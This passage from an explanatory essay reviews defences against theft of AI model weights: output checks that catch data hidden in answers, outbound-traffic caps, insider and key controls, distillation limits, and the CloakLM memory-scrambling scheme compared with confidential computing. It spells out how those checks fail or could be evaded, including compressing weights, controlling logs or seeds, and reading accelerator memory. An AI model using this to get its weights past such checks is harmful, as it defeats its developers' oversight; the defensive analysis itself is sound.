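The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻² (one honest token in 100) in their abstract, but as 10⁻² percent (one in 10,000) in their introduction. A 500-token answer would trigger about five false alarms at the higher rate, while at the lower rate there would be about one false alarm in every 20 answers. At either rate, a single alarm does not prove theft, so operators have to look for patterns across many answers. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to them to decide how.

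Their example of a 1 TB model also has a problem with units. They write that with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the check extends a theft from about one day to more than 200. Those figures are right if they meant gigabytes, but "Gb" normally means gigabits. At 1,000 gigabits (125 GB) a day, the theft would take about 8 days without the check and more than 1,600 with it. The slowdown is 200-fold in both cases.

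Their estimate of the delay may be too high for two reasons. They assume the weights can't be compressed, but 14-fold compression would cut the 200 days to two weeks. They also measure the slowdown from the check against a thief who can choose every token freely. Brown and colleagues' thief can use at most a tenth of the output even without the check, so the check would probably slow that thief by a factor of a few dozen.

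A busy commercial service may also leave more room to hide data in its answers than a laboratory machine does. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, about 5 percent of the points in the answers had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2 percent for a Llama model on their own machine. They didn't test models close to the size of today's leading ones, and they didn't test images, speech or video, so their results don't yet resolve the objection about those services.

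The method fails if the thief controls the checking machine, alters the logs, chooses the seeds or can predict which answers the machine will check. The checking machine also holds a copy of the weights, but it needs to send out little more than a verdict, so its cap on outbound traffic can be extremely low. By default, the check detects a theft only after the data has left. An operator could hold back each answer until it passes, but users would then wait longer.

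### Insiders, backups and keys

A cap slows only the traffic that passes through it. Companies need other routes, such as those for backups and for moving models between sites, and an employee with access to the storage could use one of these or carry the weights out on a disk. Narrow permissions on the stored files reduce the number of people who could do this. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary.

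Rinberg and colleagues point out that someone who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system only needs to steal the key from the main one. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so it would pass under any cap on outbound traffic. The backups therefore need the same protection as the original weights. Keeping the key in a hardware security module, as the 2024 government guidance recommends, makes it much harder to copy.

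A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training another model on the answers it receives as an ordinary customer. Developers can make this harder by limiting each customer's use or revealing less in each answer. For example, Anthropic shortens the reasoning text that customers of its Claude Fable 5 model see. According to ai.rud.is, test models trained on the shortened text gained clearly less in coding and hacking, though Anthropic doesn't yet consider the defence highly robust against deliberate attempts to bypass it.

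### Weights in the memory of rented hardware

Many developers run their models on accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips) in other companies' data centres. The weights stay in the accelerators' memory while the model is in service. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes three kinds of attacker who might read them there: one using another machine on the same infrastructure, one using another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed network, and one with physical access to the hardware. The stolen copy could then leave over a connection that the model's owner doesn't control, so the owner's cap on outbound traffic wouldn't apply to it.

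Developers may have to treat the data centre's owner as a possible attacker. Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post criticising the policy, argues that this promise has to cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Raw memory is useful to a thief because the software that runs models normally stores the weights in long, orderly blocks. CloakLM breaks up these blocks by loading the model's layers in random order and scattering their contents across the accelerator's memory. It also fills the link between the accelerator and its host with meaningless traffic to slow copying. The software can still find the weights because it keeps a private map of their locations.

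Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM by copying an accelerator's memory and trying to rebuild the models from it, assuming that the thief knew each model's design. They recovered up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't recover even 64 MB in the same time with it. CloakLM's extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Models took 9 to 36 seconds longer to load, but answers were no slower in normal use.

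These results show that CloakLM defeats existing attacks, but not that it would stop a thief who adapted to it. The weights are in memory in readable form, but in a different order. Eight minutes is a short time to copy a whole model, but a thief who had a copy could spend months, rather than eight hours, trying to recover the original order. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

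Confidential computing protects the same memory with hardware. The processor and accelerator form an isolated area that the data centre's management software can't read, and they encrypt the data sent between them. The two approaches require the model's owner to trust different things.

| | CloakLM | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Scrambles the order of the weights | Blocks access to memory and encrypts data in transit |
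| What the owner must trust | The host machine, its drivers and the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines | The chip maker's hardware and firmware, and the software inside the closed area |
| Cost | Slower loading | About 10 to 20 percent more delay |
| Remaining weakness | A thief who finds the map or works out the order | Weights are unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory |

According to Jain and colleagues, the accelerator's memory is left unencrypted because encryption would slow every calculation too much, so someone who could physically probe the chip or bypass its firmware might still read the weights. The protected area also covers at most one rack, even in NVIDIA's largest system. If a model runs across several racks, the hardware doesn't encrypt the traffic between them, and one machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole group.

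Neither approach helps against flaws like those in vLLM, because an intruder who takes over the inference server is already inside the closed area and can use CloakLM's map. But the intruder still has to send the weights out through the owner's network, where the cap on outbound traffic applies.
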